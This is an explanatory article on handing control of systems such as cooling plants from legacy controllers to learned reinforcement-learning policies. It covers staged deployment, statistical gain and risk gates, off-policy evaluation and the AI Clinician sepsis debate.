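# Handing control from a legacy controller to a learned policy: staged deployment, statistical gates and risk thresholds

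## What is handed over, and why is it done in stages?

A staged handover moves control of a running system, one portion at a time, from an established controller that its operators trust to a policy learned from data. The system might be a cooling plant, a vehicle or a program that bids for advertising space. The operators extend the learned policy's control only when the evidence so far passes a test they wrote down beforehand. The methods come mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions over time, but they also draw a good deal on statistics and safety engineering.

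### Controllers, policies and returns

A controller reads the condition of a system and sets its adjustable parts. In a chiller plant, the machinery that makes cold water for a large building, the controller is normally a rule-based "sequence of operations". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this sequence as switching equipment on and off and passing target values down to simpler control loops.

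The remaining terms are standard, and *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) explains them at textbook length. The state is the information that matters for the next decision, such as water temperatures, the cooling load, the weather and which chillers are running. An action is one choice of settings. A policy is a rule that maps what the system observes to an action. Each action is followed by a reward, a number that scores the immediate result, and the return is the sum of the rewards over a period. Many papers discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. The return matters because actions have delayed effects. For example, a plant that chills a storage tank overnight spends more at midnight to spend less at noon, which would look like a mistake if judged only by the reward at midnight.

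By this definition the controller in charge before the handover, the legacy controller, follows a policy too. Research papers call it the baseline policy, or the behaviour policy when it produced the data. The newcomer is a learned policy, a rule fitted from data, and the one learned policy now under test for more control is the candidate policy. What the operators hope to get from it is the expected gain:

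expected gain = average return of the candidate policy − average return of the legacy controller

Both averages are over the days, loads and weather that the system will meet. If the return is the negative of cost, a positive expected gain means money saved on average.

The learned policy often takes over only part of the plant's control. In the commercial-building trials that the economics survey covers, the policy adjusts the targets of a trusted controller and never drives the equipment directly.

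### The dilemma

The legacy controller's main advantage is that people know what it does. It has run through hot summers and pump failures, and its operators have learned to work around its faults. That record shows that the controller is tolerable, but not that it is efficient. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, note that building systems typically drive their chilled-water valves with a control loop that engineers tune once, at commissioning. In the simulated data centres of *LC-Opt* (2025), a controller following standard industry rules directed cooling to idle and lightly loaded equipment, yet held temperatures in the ideal range only about 77% of the time.

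A candidate policy might do better than the legacy controller, but it is hard to find out. A building runs one control system at a time, so nobody observes what the other would have cost on the same day. Past records help only partly, because they show the results of the legacy controller's actions, and the candidate is of interest where it would act differently. Live interaction may do harm, but Bista concludes that it is usually needed to establish a learned policy's true value.

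Since September 2026, Ali and colleagues' learned controller has been computing valve positions for 104 air-conditioning units in a hotel, but the building has executed none of these positions. They also replayed sixty days of records through a newer version of the controller. They conclude that they can show in advance that a policy is fit to take control, but can show that it outperforms the old loop only in an active pilot. They judge fitness by measures such as how far the policy's valve positions are from the old loop's and whether its larger departures go in the physically sensible direction, and a policy could do well on all of these without saving energy.

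Staging does not dissolve the dilemma. It breaks one large gamble into several smaller ones, and lets the operators stop after any of them.

### The usual order of stages

A stage is a period in which the candidate policy has a fixed amount of control under fixed conditions. The stage's exposure is how much operation the candidate controls during it, measured in hours, miles, users or decisions.

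| Stage | Who acts on the real system | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on logged data or in a simulator | The legacy controller | None |
| Shadow mode | The legacy controller, while the candidate's choices go into a record | None, though the inputs are live |
| Recommendations | A person, who may decline | Only the recommendations that the person carries out |
| Small share or narrow range | The candidate, inside tight limits | A few units, users or hours, or small departures everywhere |
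| Wider control | The candidate, inside looser limits | Grows step by step, in amount and in variety of conditions |
| Full control with a fallback | The candidate, until something stops or overrules it | All operation within the agreed conditions |

No standard sets this list of stages. Bista's version has six steps, three of them before shadow mode. It goes straight from shadow mode to a "canary", a limited live trial, with no stage in which people carry out the policy's recommendations. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports, however, that Google's data-centre cooling moved from recommendations that operators carried out to direct control between 2016 and 2018.

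The tests on logged data (records of states, actions and outcomes from the legacy controller's time in charge) need few resources and put nothing at risk. Their usefulness depends on coverage, which is how well the records represent the actions that the candidate would take. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots and other physical systems, concludes that estimates from logs can help choose between policies but cannot validate behaviour that the logs do not support. A simulator can try any action, but its results are only as accurate as its model. Ali and colleagues built their first simulator from a building's records and found that, for 26 of 45 units, simulated valve opening and energy use moved in opposite directions, although the two rose together in the raw records. They corrected the fault and later stopped using the simulator.

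Shadow mode keeps exposure at zero but gives the candidate live inputs, with real delays and sensor faults. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested software upgrades for embodied agents and found that shadow running exposed 8 cases of unstable retrying and 17 of drifting behaviour per experimental run that isolated testing had missed. But the legacy controller still decides what happens next, so operators see the candidate's choices one at a time, from states the legacy controller produced. They don't see where a whole day of the candidate's own choices would lead.

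Exposure first rises above zero when the policy starts making recommendations to an operator. This stage produces the first outcomes, but they depend on both the policy and the operator. A cautious operator will probably decline the most unusual suggestions, so most of the evidence will come from the most conventional ones.

Direct control then starts small, in one of two ways. Operators can limit the candidate's share of the work, giving it one chiller or 1% of the bids and letting it act freely there. Or they can limit the range of its actions, giving it the whole plant but keeping every setting within, say, a degree of the legacy controller's choice. A narrow range limits the damage from any single action, but it also limits the gain, which makes the gain harder to detect.

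*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents that modify themselves, says that a limited live trial should have an explicit stop condition and a named authority to stop it. It also warns that going back to the old configuration does not undo irreversible side effects. This applies to machinery too. Operators can restore the legacy controller in seconds, but doing so does not repair a burnt-out compressor.

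Wider control adds hours of operation and, at least as important, a greater variety of conditions. A trial in a mild April includes no August heatwave and may not include a chiller failure. The permission therefore usually specifies operating conditions, the range of situations in which the policy may act. Even at full control, a fallback stays in place. The fallback is another controller, often the legacy one, or a safe state, and it takes over when the learned policy stops or is overruled.

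### Two kinds of gate, two kinds of error

The candidate must pass a test, called a gate, before it moves to the next stage and gets more control. The test is fixed in advance because an operator who chooses one after seeing the data can nearly always find one that the candidate passes.

At a gain gate, the operators check whether the expected gain is above a set level. They compute a lower confidence bound, a value that lies below the true gain with a chosen probability such as 95%, and open the next stage if the bound is above that level. At a risk gate, they check whether the rate of a named harm, such as a collision or an overheated server room, is below a set threshold. Here they compute an upper confidence bound, because they need to know how high the true rate could plausibly be.

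Passing one gate doesn't show that a policy will pass the other. Bista gives a hypothetical example of two policies for routing network traffic. The greedy policy carries 115 megabits per second on average and the careful one 98, so the greedy policy wins on average throughput. For urgent traffic, however, 95% of messages arrive within 9.8 milliseconds under the greedy policy and within 5.4 under the careful one, and only the careful policy meets the service agreement. An operator could include delays in the return as a penalty, but without a separate risk gate, enough extra throughput would then make up for any number of late messages.

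Either gate can make two kinds of error. A false pass lets through a worse policy or, at a risk gate, one that is too dangerous. A false hold keeps out a better policy. A false pass tends to show up eventually as extra costs or an accident, but a false hold leaves no trace because accounts don't record savings that never happened.

Much of the research literature guards mainly against the false pass, in which an inadequate policy is approved. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) lets the user choose a minimum performance and a probability δ, and its algorithm returns a policy below that minimum with probability at most δ. When no candidate passes, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy can stay in place. The paper acknowledges that the method tends to need more data than ordinary reinforcement learning before it improves the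 policy. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) argues that forcing a decision can be harmful where evidence is weak, and that deferring to an expert or a trusted baseline may be the responsible choice.

A hold also has drawbacks. For a given amount of data, a stricter gate reduces false passes but increases false holds, and only more or cleaner data can reduce both. The most informative data come from exposure, so the same dilemma recurs at every gate on a smaller scale.

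### Two senses of "safe"

The word "safe" causes more confusion in this field than any other. The line of research that Thomas and colleagues belong to goes by the name of safe policy improvement, and its central promise has roughly this form:

Pr( average return of new policy ≥ average return of baseline − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ζ is the permitted shortfall and δ is the permitted chance of error, so the new policy is probably no more than ζ worse on average. The probability is over the random data from which the algorithm chose the policy. Setting δ to 5% therefore does not mean that the policy behaves well on 95% of days. Thomas and colleagues similarly note that when they call a policy safe, they are making a statement about our belief given the data, not about the policy itself.

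In ordinary speech, a safe cooling plant is one that does not overheat, but the formula contains nothing about overheating. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) notes that a leading method in this family offers approximate guarantees of improvement over a baseline that its users assume to be safe, but no guarantee that the resulting policy is safe. Even if the baseline is perfectly safe, a new policy can beat its average return by saving a little every day while causing a rare breakdown that the baseline never had.

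*VESPA* (2026) shows that a high average return can hide the few starting states from which a policy fails. It tested six policies for balancing a pole on a moving cart, a standard test problem, and all six had near-maximal average return. A formal check over the possible starting states could not certify any of them as safe for 200 steps. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) proposes measuring the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes and calling a policy tail-safe only if that figure stays within the safety budget. This is a clear improvement on the plain average, but it is still too coarse for real disasters, because a failure that happens once in many thousands of hours would probably not occur during the evaluation.

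So the gain gate tests whether a policy is "safe" in the research sense. Showing that it is safe in the everyday sense, meaning that a named harm is rare enough, requires separate evidence, which the risk gate checks.

### An example plant

All the calculations below use the same invented cooling plant, which costs 100 units a day to run under its legacy controller. The candidate policy's true saving is 8 units a day, but the plant's operators can only estimate it from measurements.

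The daily cost is noisy because weather and load affect it whichever controller is running. The operators therefore pair each day under the candidate with a similar day under the legacy controller and compare their costs, which removes some of the noise. The remaining noise is still large, with a standard deviation of 20 units in the difference between paired days.

The named harm is damaging overheating, which the operators tolerate at most once in 10,000 hours. The example leaves open whether the candidate stays within that limit, so approving it for its savings alone could still be a false pass. Rejecting it for lack of savings would be a false hold.

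## Can logged data show that a new policy is better before it acts?

Logged data can show that a new policy is better before it acts, but only under conditions that many legacy controllers do not meet. Off-policy evaluation estimates the average return of one policy from records that a different policy produced. The records must cover the actions the new policy would take, and the analyst must know, or be able to estimate, how often the legacy controller took each action.

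### Reweighting the past

The basic tool is importance sampling. Suppose that the example plant's legacy controller varies its settings at random to some extent. On some past days it will have behaved much as the candidate would, and those days are evidence about the candidate. The analyst counts them more heavily and counts the other days less. The record of one day's states, actions and rewards is a trajectory, and its weight is a product over its steps:

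weight = ∏ₜ [ candidate's probability of action aₜ in state sₜ ÷ legacy controller's probability of aₜ in sₜ ]

The estimate of the candidate's average return is the average of weight × return over all logged trajectories. A trajectory's weight is the probability of its actions under the candidate divided by their probability under the legacy controller. A sequence of actions that is five times as likely under the candidate gets a weight of 5, which makes up for its being underrepresented in the logs. The weather and the physics of the plant affect both controllers in the same way, so they cancel out of the ratio and don't need to be modeled. Over many repetitions, the estimate is right on average.

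Any single estimate can be far off, however, because the weights multiply. Suppose the plant's controller picks one of two water temperatures ten times a day. The legacy controller picks the warmer one 10% of the time and the candidate 50%. Each warm choice in the log multiplies the day's weight by 5, so a day of ten warm choices has a weight of 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million. The legacy controller produces such a day once in ten billion days on average. Each cool choice multiplies the weight by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. About 74% of logged days have at most one warm choice, which gives them a weight of about 0.025 or less. Nearly all the weight therefore falls on days that the logs probably don't contain.

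The variance can be calculated exactly from the average weight, which is 1, and the average squared weight. For one step, the average squared weight is 0.1 × 5² + 0.9 × 0.56², or about 2.78. For ten independent steps it is 2.78¹⁰, or about 27,000, so the standard deviation is about 165 times the average. If every day costs roughly 100 units, the plain estimate needs about 4.3 million logged days, nearly 12,000 years, before its standard error falls to 8 units, the candidate's entire saving. With twenty decisions a day, the average squared weight would be 27,000 squared, or more than 700 million.

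Analysts measure this loss with the effective sample size, (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights). This is roughly the number of days of running the candidate itself that would give as much information as the logs. In this example, 27,000 logged days give about as much information as one such day.

The problem is worse when the legacy controller is deterministic. A rule-based sequence of operations always takes the same action for the same readings, so the logs never contain the actions on which the candidate differs, and there is nothing to reweight. If the candidate is also deterministic and disagrees even once in a day, that day gets zero weight. Thomas and colleagues note that importance sampling underestimates the candidate's return when the two policies do not share the same possible actions. That error is on the cautious side only because they rescaled returns to run from 0 to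 1. With raw costs, the zero-weight days would count as having zero cost, and the estimate would understate the candidate's cost.

Operators can create the missing variation by making the legacy controller occasionally choose actions at random. This is a mild live experiment, and they would have to begin it long before they had a candidate policy to test.

### From an estimate to a gate

Since an estimate this unstable cannot open a gate by itself, Thomas and colleagues put a lower confidence bound around it. For a given required level of performance and allowed error δ, High Confidence Policy Improvement has four steps:

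1. Split the logged trajectories, one fifth for searching and four fifths for testing.
2. Search the first part for a single candidate. The search prefers the policy with the best predicted return among those it predicts will pass the coming test. If it predicts that none will, it takes the one with the highest predicted lower bound.
3. On the second part, compute the candidate's importance-weighted returns, and from these a lower bound that holds with probability 1 − δ.
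4. If the bound reaches the required level, return the candidate for deployment. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

So the search looks for the best policy that can be confirmed with the remaining data, which may not be the best policy overall. Most of the data go to the test because the test provides the guarantee.

The restriction to one candidate matters because each test wrongly approves a bad policy with probability up to δ. If an analyst tests two policies on the same data and takes whichever passes, the chance of a mistake can reach 2δ. With twenty bad candidates, a 5% error rate and independent tests, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 64%. This multiple comparisons problem also arises when engineers adjust a failed candidate and test it again on the same logs. The logs don't record the number of attempts, so someone has to count them separately.

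With little data, the search tends to find policies that look excellent on the fifth of the data it uses and then fail. Thomas and colleagues therefore offer a version that considers only mixtures of the old policy and a new one. It chooses the proportions by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting on part of the search data and checking on the rest. If the old policy takes an action 40% of the time, an even mixture takes it between 20% and 70% of the time.

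### Three ways to compute the bound

The strictest of the paper's three bounds is a concentration inequality, a formula that holds for any distribution of non-negative values. Write X for the importance-weighted returns, n for their number and c for a cap:

lower bound = average of min(X, c) − 7c·ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − s·√(2·ln(2/δ) / n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the capped values. The cap removes the very large weights, and because it can only pull the average down, the result is still a valid lower bound. But a high cap can make the bound too low to be useful. With 700 test trajectories, δ at 5% and returns between 0 and 1, the second term alone lowers the bound by 0.12 at a cap of 10 and by 1.2, more than the full range of returns, at a cap of 100. The procedure sets aside a twentieth of the values to choose a cap and computes the bound on the rest.

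The second bound is an ordinary one-sided t-test, which assumes that the average of X follows a normal distribution. This is nearly true with enough data, but a few enormous weights can greatly increase the amount needed. The third is the bootstrap. The analyst draws 2,000 new samples from the observed values, with replacement, and calculates the bound from the spread of their averages after correcting for skew. This method assumes that the original sample resembles the true distribution, so it cannot account for rare large weights that the sample missed.

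Thomas and colleagues first compared the three over 100,000 trials on an artificial distribution with a long upper tail. They then repeated the comparison on Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley.

| Bound | Extra assumption | Error on the long-tailed distribution, with 5% allowed | Trajectories needed to improve on Mountain Car |
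|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration inequality | None | Zero | 900, or 400 with cross-validation |
| t-test | The average is normally distributed | Low at first, rising towards 5% with more data | Between the other two |
| Bootstrap | The sample resembles the true distribution | About 5% at every sample size | As few as 50, in the repeated version described below |

On Mountain Car, the procedures wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time, against an allowed 5%. They made no wrong approvals on a small grid puzzle or on an advertising problem built from a large company's data. These low error rates are reassuring, but they also mean the procedures are stricter than the user asked for and probably hold back some good policies.

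The experiments also had advantages that a cooling plant would lack, since their starting policies chose at random with probabilities that the researchers knew exactly. The guarantee assumes that the future behaves like the past, and Thomas and colleagues describe their guarantees as only approximate where it does not. A smaller problem is that they set the required level to an estimate of the old policy's performance, and δ does not cover the error in that estimate.

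### Testing again when more data arrive

A result of "No Solution Found" is rarely final, because logs keep growing. Thomas and colleagues' repeated version, Daedalus, runs the best policy approved so far for a batch of trajectories, adds a fifth of them to the search data and the rest to the test data, and repeats the procedure. When a new policy passes and looks better than the others, Daedalus adds it to the approved list and empties the test set. Approved policies take control during this process, so it is already a small-scale staged handover.

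Repeating the procedure improves results because each improved policy produces logs from better parts of the problem, and these logs give tighter bounds on policies that are better still. With 200 trajectories on Mountain Car, under the t-test and the bootstrap, running the procedure once reached an average return of about 0.6, while repeating it reached between 0.7 and 0.86.

Error also accumulates over repeated rounds, and the original paper understates by how much. It bounds the probability of approving at least one bad policy over k rounds at min{1, 2δ}, which cannot be right in general because the bound does not depend on k. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to min{1, kδ}. If δ is 5% per round, the bound is 50% after ten rounds and reaches 100% after twenty, where it guarantees nothing. Thomas adds that the true probability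 may be lower. If the rounds were independent, it would be 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ, or 40% after ten, but they share search data and he leaves open whether this formula holds. An operator who wants a 5% bound over ten rounds can allow 0.5% in each, but every round will then need more data.

The experiments used a variant that never empties the test set. Each test then has more data, but earlier test results influence which candidate comes next, so the test is no longer fully independent of the candidate. Thomas and colleagues expect the concentration inequality to be conservative enough to outweigh this flaw, but the bootstrap has no such extra margin.

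In *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022) asked when an operator should switch from an existing controller to a learned policy. In each round they drew 300 new Mountain Car trajectories from a mediocre controller that acted at random 30% of the time, used 20 for training and kept the other 280 for the test. Drawing new data each round avoids the problem of reusing test data, but a bad policy still has ten chances to pass over ten rounds.

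The study's main result came from comparing three estimators, all with bootstrap bounds. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories, which adds some bias but greatly reduces variance. The model-based estimator fits a model of the system to the logs and runs the candidate policy inside it. The doubly robust estimator starts from a model's predictions and uses the weights to correct their errors. Two of the three learning methods produced policies that beat the old controller. Weighted importance sampling never detected the improvement, but the other two estimators did, in one case by the fourth round.

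That result supports using models, but it may not carry over to more complex systems because Mountain Car has only two state variables, position and speed, and simple physics. A bootstrap measures uncertainty from limited data, but it can miss errors caused by the model's form. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) adds that doubly robust estimates still depend on the effective sample size because they use the same weights.

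### Abstaining, and checking coverage first

Two recent proposals address weak evidence before the final test. In one, Sawarni and colleagues let the candidate policy abstain. Their algorithm finds a group of policies that all score close to the best. It abstains on cases where members of the group disagree with the top scorer, and the baseline policy decides those cases instead. The candidate then departs from the baseline only where the near-best policies agree, so fewer changes need support from the data.

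They try several versions that differ in how often they abstain, and correct for the extra comparisons by testing each of the k versions at error level δ/k (a Bonferroni correction). With five versions and a total error level of 5%, each is tested at 1%, so the bound lies 2.33 standard errors below the estimate instead of 1.64. They also test the difference between candidate and baseline, which avoids treating an estimated baseline as a known number.

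In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the method accepted a worse policy no more than 5% of the time. With 1,000 records or more, it found improvements more often than two versions of High Confidence Policy Improvement, and the improvements were larger. With 500 or fewer, a simpler learner that never abstains did better. The setting is much easier than a cooling plant because each case involves one choice between two treatments, so no weights are multiplied together. The theory also requires that both treatments have some minimum chance of occurring in every kind of case, and a deterministic legacy controller does not meet that requirement.

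Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, proposes two gates in sequence. At the first, the coverage gate, the analyst asks whether the logs can support a verdict at all. For each step of the task, the analyst estimates how much more often the candidate would meet a given situation and action than the logs do, and treats these ratios as weights. The logs pass if:

- the effective sample size is at least 200 at every step;
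- 99% of the weights are no greater than 30;
- 95% of the records have a leverage score of 0.5 or less. Leverage measures how far an estimate hangs on a single record, from 0 to 1.

If the logs fail the thresholds, the operator should not deploy the policy, and should report a range for its value rather than claim an improvement. Steier calls the thresholds practical defaults and advises stricter ones when the stakes are higher. At the second gate, the certificate gate, the operator computes an upper bound on how far the policy falls short of the best possible one, and deploys it only if that bound is within a set tolerance.

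Steier's worked example is a 10-by-10 grid that a policy crosses in 30 steps, with 5,000 logged episodes of random movement. The effective sample size is 74, the 99th-percentile weight is 115 and the leverage figure is 0.81, so the logs fail all three checks. The candidate policy then runs 200 more episodes with some random moves added. With these included, the figures are 312, 21 and 0.42, and the logs pass. The certificate is then 0.12, against a tolerance of 0.15.

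The coverage gate improves on going straight to a confidence bound because it separates cases where the candidate is no better from cases where the records are insufficient to judge. But the example should worry an operator for two reasons. The remedy for poor coverage was to let the candidate act, which is what the gate was meant to authorise. The certificate also measures distance from the best possible policy rather than expected gain over the legacy controller. If the legacy controller is itself within 0.05 of the best, a candidate certified to within 0.12 could easily be worse.

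### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to judge from logs alone that a new policy is better comes from medicine. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure in response to infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the right doses remain uncertain. In 2018, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, presented a policy that recommends doses of both. The doctors are the legacy controller in this example.

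The team grouped patients' measurements into 750 states and doses of the two treatments into 25 combinations, with one decision every four hours. Survival scored +100 and death −100. They built 500 versions of the policy from a Boston hospital's records, kept the one with the highest lower bound on its value under weighted importance sampling, and evaluated it on 79,073 admissions to other American hospitals. The policy's median estimated value was 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors. Imperial College's press release, by Wighton, was headlined *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

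Choosing the best of 500 versions on one dataset risks a multiple comparisons problem, and testing on a second set of hospitals was a sensible remedy. But testing on new patients does not correct faults that both databases share, and the most serious objections concerned such faults.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, including Komorowski, described some of these problems before the AI Clinician paper was published. Their 2018 paper, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, applied similar methods to 19,275 sepsis patients from the same Boston database. They point out that when a policy recommends only one dose at each step, only patients whose doctors matched it at every step count as evidence. Patient histories in the AI Clinician's data average about 14 steps. If doctors chose the recommended dose half the time, independently at each step, one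 history in 16,384 would match throughout, or about one of the roughly 17,000 admissions in the Boston data. The AI Clinician's developers gave every patient some weight by treating their policy as if it chose some other dose 1% of the time, but the histories that matched closely still dominated.

Gottesman and colleagues found that the unweighted estimates varied by many orders of magnitude more than the possible range of −100 to +100. A model-based estimate varied much less but was far too high, at about 70. By their reckoning, a value of 50 already means that nobody dies. Their learned policy seemed to do better than the doctors when they used a doubly robust estimator, but this possible lead vanished when they used an estimator without a model.

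The results also depended on how the analyst summarised a patient. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups and repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices. The AI Clinician had a related weakness. When its developers kept the policy fixed and re-estimated the doctors' behaviour from 500 different groupings, the policy's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound in 66% of them, well short of 95%.

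Logged data can also mislead through confounding, which occurs when the analysis omits something that influences both the treatment and the outcome. Doctors give the sickest patients the most aggressive treatment, and many of those patients die. If the records do not fully capture how sick they were, aggressive treatment looks harmful. Gottesman and colleagues saw learned policies recommend minimal treatment for very sick patients, apparently because almost no such patients in the data had gone untreated, so minimal treatment had no recorded failures and looked better than treatments that did.

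Jeter and colleagues (2019) criticized the AI Clinician in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Their strongest criticism was that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors under the same kind of evaluation. They also questioned the four-hour steps, the quality of the second database and the choice of long-term survival over blood pressure as the goal. Finally, they showed one patient for whom their own reconstruction of the policy made poor recommendations.

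Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) made several good points in their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Jeter and colleagues had not reproduced the original policy, because they rebuilt it with a different model on 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. Evidence from a single patient also proves little. Raising blood pressure in the short term can worsen survival, which is a fair reason to reward survival. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four-hour intervals are coarse and called them a compromise with the available data.

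They explained that the estimator scores the no-drug policy only on the healthiest patients, because it discards every patient who received a drug. They argued that the AI Clinician could not be benefiting in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. This answers the specific objection, but their explanation also concedes that the estimator can rank an absurd policy above the doctors because of which patients happen to match it. A policy that gives more drugs could gain from a different selection of patients that nobody has noticed.

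They also defended the policy's coverage, reporting that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, nearly a third, it was rarer. They also reported that their model of patients predicted a death rate of 22.47% under the doctors' own treatment, close to the actual rate of 22.5%. That close match tests the model on treatments doctors actually gave, while the claim that the policy is better depends on treatments they mostly did not give.

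The two sides were closer on what to do next. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" to direct drug doses and needed prospective testing, on new patients as they arrive. The AI Clinician therefore did not meet the standard of a gain gate. The records justified a trial but did not support the claims of superiority.

Later work has mostly supported the criticisms of the method, but it has not settled whether the policy would help patients. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes a further critique, from 2019, that this kind of learning may recommend dangerous treatments for severely ill patients because the estimated values of rare actions can be high but noisy. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, a study of a sedative in intensive care, reports effective sample sizes of 3 out of 2,531 patients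 and 8 out of 274, and concludes that these are too small to judge its policy with reasonable certainty. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) instead defined four clinical hazards and examined the AI Clinician against them, which is closer to a risk gate than to an estimate of average return. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, still treats most outputs of such systems as hypotheses and notes that the usual assumption of no unmeasured confounding is rarely true.

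A cooling plant's controller acts only on readings that the logs can store, so hidden reasons for its actions are rare, apart from manual overrides. But importance sampling needs variation in past actions, and the controller hardly varies what it does. Hospital doctors' decisions vary a great deal, but some of their reasons are never recorded.

The newest sepsis work builds this limit into the design of the policy. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) notes that a policy that only maximises estimated value drifts towards treatments that analysts cannot verify from the records. The paper's policy balances estimated value against closeness to the recorded treatments, and has an explicit formula for its action probabilities so that analysts can compute the weights.

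## How can a new policy depart from the old one only where the data support it?

High Confidence Policy Improvement accepts or rejects a candidate policy as a whole. A candidate that saves money in mild weather, which the logs cover well, can therefore fail because of its behaviour in heatwaves, which the logs hardly cover. Other methods of safe policy improvement work state by state, and let the learning algorithm change the legacy controller's behaviour only where the logs hold enough evidence.

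### The problem in symbols

These methods mostly describe the system as a Markov decision process. It has a finite list of states and actions, a reward for each action in each state, and fixed probabilities for the state that comes next. Those probabilities may depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything relevant, such as how full a storage tank is. Let M* be the true process, π_b the legacy controller, π the new policy and ρ(π, M) the average return of π in a process M. In these symbols, the requirement for safe policy improvement is:

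Pr( ρ(π, M*) ≥ ρ(π_b, M*) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

As before, ζ is the permitted shortfall and δ is the permitted chance of error. With ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the operator accepts a 5% chance that the new policy is more than 0.1 worse than the legacy controller. An algorithm can always meet this requirement by keeping the legacy controller, so the task is to find the best policy that meets it.

Nobody knows M*, so the algorithm estimates it by counting. If the logs contain 40 visits to a state-action pair (one action taken in one state) and the cooling load rose after 30 of them, the estimated probability of a rise is 75%. An algorithm that treats such estimates as exact tends to favor actions that were merely lucky, because a setting tried once on a day that went well looks perfect. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, simulated customers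 using a website and found that policies computed this way could be much worse than the legacy policy when data were scarce.

### Comparing both policies in the same environment

One remedy is to find the policy with the highest worst-case return across all environments consistent with the logs. The algorithm approves that policy only if its worst-case return is at least as high as the legacy controller's best-case return.

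Petrik and colleagues show why this test is too conservative. In their example, the model is exact in one state, where the legacy controller chooses an action that is 1 unit worse than the best one. In another state both policies act identically, but the result could be very good or very bad. The legacy controller's total return is therefore +10 or −10, and the better policy's is +11 or −9. The test compares the new policy's worst return with the legacy controller's best, so it would reject even a copy of the legacy controller (−10 against +10). It also rejects the better policy (−9 against +10), although that policy's return is 1 unit higher in either case.

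They propose comparing the two policies inside the same plausible environment, and looking for the policy whose smallest advantage is largest:

maximise over π: the minimum, over plausible M, of [ ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M) ]

In the example this minimum is 1, so the better policy passes. The operators of the example plant do something similar when they pair days with similar weather, because anything that affects both controllers equally cancels out when they compare the two. This approach is called minimising robust baseline regret.

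The best policy under this criterion may have to choose at random. Suppose one change to the controller gains 1 unit in the first of two plausible environments and nothing in the second, while another change does the reverse. Neither change alone guarantees any gain, but choosing between them at random with equal probability guarantees an average gain of half a unit.

A more serious difficulty is computation. Petrik and colleagues prove that the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Even finding the least favourable environment for two given policies is NP-hard. Their approximate algorithm makes the problem tractable by treating the model as exact for the legacy controller's own actions, because the logs contain so many of them. They tested it on a simulated battery used to buy and sell electricity. The battery's physics was known, so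 only the moves between 10 price levels were uncertain, instead of all 1,000 state-action pairs. The approximate algorithm did best in most cases, though the averages cover only five runs.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) points out that if the legacy controller takes every action at least some of the time, the approximation treats the whole model as exact and no longer adds any caution. If the legacy controller never varies, the logs contain nothing about the alternatives. The battery avoids this problem because prices move the same way whatever the controller does. The weather at a cooling plant is also unaffected by the controller, but the chillers' response depends on the setting it chooses.

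### Copying the legacy controller where data are thin

Laroche and colleagues offer a much simpler rule, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline, and has nothing to do with the statistical bootstrap. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Count how often each state-action pair occurs in the logs.
2. Mark every pair that occurs fewer than N times.
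3. Give each marked action the same probability that the legacy controller gives it.
4. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest estimated long-run return.
5. Re-estimate the returns under the resulting policy, and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

In one of the paper's examples, the legacy controller chooses among four actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The first and fourth actions are rare in the logs, so the algorithm leaves their probabilities unchanged. It gives the remaining 0.7 to the third action, which has a higher estimated return than the second. The new probabilities are 0.1, 0, 0.7 and 0.2. Even if the fourth action has the highest estimated return, its probability stays at 0.2, because the estimate rests on too few visits.

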